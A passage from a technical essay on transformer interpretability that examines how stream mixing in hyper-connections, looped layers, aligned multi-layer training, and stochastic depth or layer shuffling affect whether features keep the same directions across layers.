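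They first checked how much the streams mix. The matrix B mixed them noticeably in the earliest layers but was close to the identity in most later ones. B could relabel the streams between any two blocks by permuting them, but because it mostly stays near the identity, stream 2 at one layer is mostly the continuation of stream 2 at the layer before. This makes it possible to follow a stream through the network.

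Alimaskina and colleagues measured how much the blocks read from and write to each stream by averaging the weights in A and C over many tokens and computing each stream's share. One stream soon supplied most of the blocks' input and received most of their output. Its vectors also grew much longer than those of the other streams. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that the imbalance reinforces itself, because a stream with longer vectors contributes more to what later blocks read.

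To study the features, they trained a crosscoder at every second layer, with a separate vector for each feature in each of the four streams. They assigned each feature to the stream where its vector was longest. Most features belonged to one stream at the earliest layers and to another from layer 4 onwards. This second stream was also the one that dominated reading and writing.

This last result is less independent than it seems, because a stream with longer vectors will tend to have longer feature vectors too. The crosscoders could also be used to test more directly for shared semantics, since a high cosine between a feature's vectors in two streams would mean that the streams use the same direction for it. Alimaskina and colleagues report the lengths of the vectors but not the angles between them.

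They also trained models in which only every sixth mixing matrix could change and the others were fixed at the identity. A second change, Learned Stream Scaling, multiplied the initial copies by slightly different learned numbers, one for each coordinate, so the streams no longer started out identical. The table gives perplexities (lower is better). The models were trained on OpenWebText, and C4 is a different collection.

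| Model | Medium, OpenWebText | Medium, C4 | Large, OpenWebText | Large, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mixing learned | 26.22 | 57.32 | 24.51 | 50.95 |
| Most mixing fixed at the identity | 25.93 | 53.94 | 24.54 | 55.15 |
| Learned Stream Scaling | 25.65 | 54.20 | 24.29 | 51.23 |

Fixing most of the mixing did not harm the medium model, but it made the large one clearly worse on C4. Stream scaling made the streams' vectors more equal in length and lowered perplexity in seven of eight comparisons, which included two further test sets. So one stream dominates at least partly because the streams start as identical copies.

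Xie and colleagues found that mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. But they added the three sets of weights one at a time, starting with mixing, so their test doesn't show how much the read and write weights would help alone. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) finds that learned read and write weights and unconstrained mixing each help, but that the doubly stochastic constraint reduces the gain from mixing. This would explain why keeping the mixing fixed in mHC does so little harm.

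If blocks read mainly from one stream, the model is close to an ordinary residual network, and the earlier experimental findings about single streams should largely apply. A stream that blocks hardly read is also only loosely tied to the others, because an error in its frame would barely affect the blocks' inputs. The shares were also uneven with 2, 8 or 16 streams, though less so with 16. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is almost 800 times larger than the largest of these models, so its streams may behave differently. DeepSeek has published the weights, so other researchers can check this.

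Training could also make the streams differ. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives different streams different objectives, which may lead them to hold different features. However, any streams that the blocks combine still need the same frame.

### The same weights on every pass

A looped Transformer applies the same group of layers several times. If the group is a single block, it applies the same read matrix to the state on every pass, just as it does at every token position. The passes would therefore have to share a frame, as the token positions do, even without a residual connection.

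When a repeated group has several layers, the repetition ties only states at the same point in the loop. Any tie between states at different points depends on the residual connection, as in any other Transformer.

Repeated weights also make it more costly to give a direction a new meaning. In an ordinary network, a block can move "plural" to the second axis, and later layers can learn to read it there. In a loop, the same neurons read the second axis on the next pass. If they treat it as "French", they will mistake the moved feature for French. A loop can still change directions if the change is part of its computation. For example, a block could rotate "plural" by a quarter turn on every pass:

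| Pass | "Plural" lies along | Input to a neuron that reads the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0 |

Such a rotation could act as a counter for which pass the network is on. For most features it would be unhelpful, because the block would need separate neurons to detect the feature in each direction the rotation gives it. Training also discourages such rotations, because each weight's gradient is summed over passes, just as it is over token positions.

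A high cosine similarity between successive passes of a looped model may not show that they share semantics. Many loops may settle after a few passes, and the cosine is then close to 1 only because the block writes very little. A better test would train a sparse autoencoder on the states of an early pass and apply it to a later pass in which the network is still computing its answer. Frozen language models that were never trained to loop tolerate a second, shortened pass through a few middle layers, so the passes of a model trained to loop should have at least as much in common.

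### Training every layer for the same classifier

An objective can reward shared directions explicitly. In the aligned training of Jiang and colleagues, the last layer's classifier W also reads every earlier layer, and the loss is a weighted sum of the prediction errors:

loss = Σₗ λₗ · CE(Wh⁽ˡ⁾, y), with λₗ = 2l / (L(L + 1)).

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the state after layer l, y is the correct answer, CE is the usual classification loss, and L is the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, the last layer has a weight of 0.154 and the first has 0.013. Equal weights improved the early layers but made the final one worse.

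This loss removes a freedom that plain networks have. In the network of two matrices, we could rotate the hidden vector because only the next matrix used it. If a fixed classifier also uses the vector, rotating it changes the classifier's scores and therefore the loss. So aligned training could tie the layers together even without residual connections.

However, the loss constrains only the directions that affect the classifier's scores. DeiT-S has a hidden size of 384, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at least 374 dimensions have no direct effect on the scores. With 1,000 classes or a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every direction can affect the scores, but the loss still favors only features that help predict the answer. The representation of "noun" might differ at every layer as long as each layer's state gives the correct prediction.

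With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training images rose until the last of the 12 layers. After aligned training, it was close to its final value by about layer 7. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 with aligned training, and the intermediate layers of both made better predictions. A loss term that only rewarded high cosine similarity with the last layer had little effect. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this term makes the layers' states similar without making them more useful for telling the classes apart.

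Aligned training lets the model stop early when an intermediate layer makes a high-confidence prediction. Using a single classifier for all layers also saves memory, since a separate one for each of GPT-2's 12 layers would increase the model from 117 to 542 million parameters. On ImageNet, the model with aligned training ran 1.36 times as fast as the standard model, with an accuracy of 77.96 per cent compared with 80.28 per cent. With separate classifiers, the model ran 1.42 times as fast and reached 78.32 per cent.

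The drop of 2.3 percentage points combines the effects of the new objective and of stopping early, so we can't tell how much of it comes from shared directions alone. But Jiang and colleagues alternated the aligned loss with the ordinary loss because earlier work had reported that the aligned loss weakens the last layer. This suggests a conflict between making early states readable for the final classifier and preparing them for the layers that follow.

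### Leaving out or shuffling layers during training

Stochastic depth also rewards shared directions, because it makes the layers unreliable. Each training step skips a random set of blocks, and the residual connection carries the state past them. Suppose one block moves "plural" from the first axis to the second, and training skips that block 20 per cent of the time. A later neuron that reads only the second axis then misses the feature whenever the block is skipped. If the feature has to move five times, with the same chance of failure each time, all five moves succeed only 33 per cent of the time. A feature that stays where the first block wrote it can be read from the same axis whichever later blocks are skipped.

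Training with layers in random order penalises moving a feature between directions even more. If one block moves a feature from axis 1 to axis 2 and another moves it from axis 2 to axis 3, running them in reverse order leaves the feature on axis 2 instead of axis 3. Each layer must also read states from many depths, so features should keep their directions across more layers than in an ordinary Transformer. Unlike in aligned training, this pressure applies to every feature that a later block uses, even if the final classifier doesn't read it.

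A network trained with shuffled layers would probably do worse on tasks that need a fixed sequence of steps, such as the arithmetic problems that Llama-2 handled badly when its layers were rearranged. It would have to learn such tasks without relying on any particular layer order.
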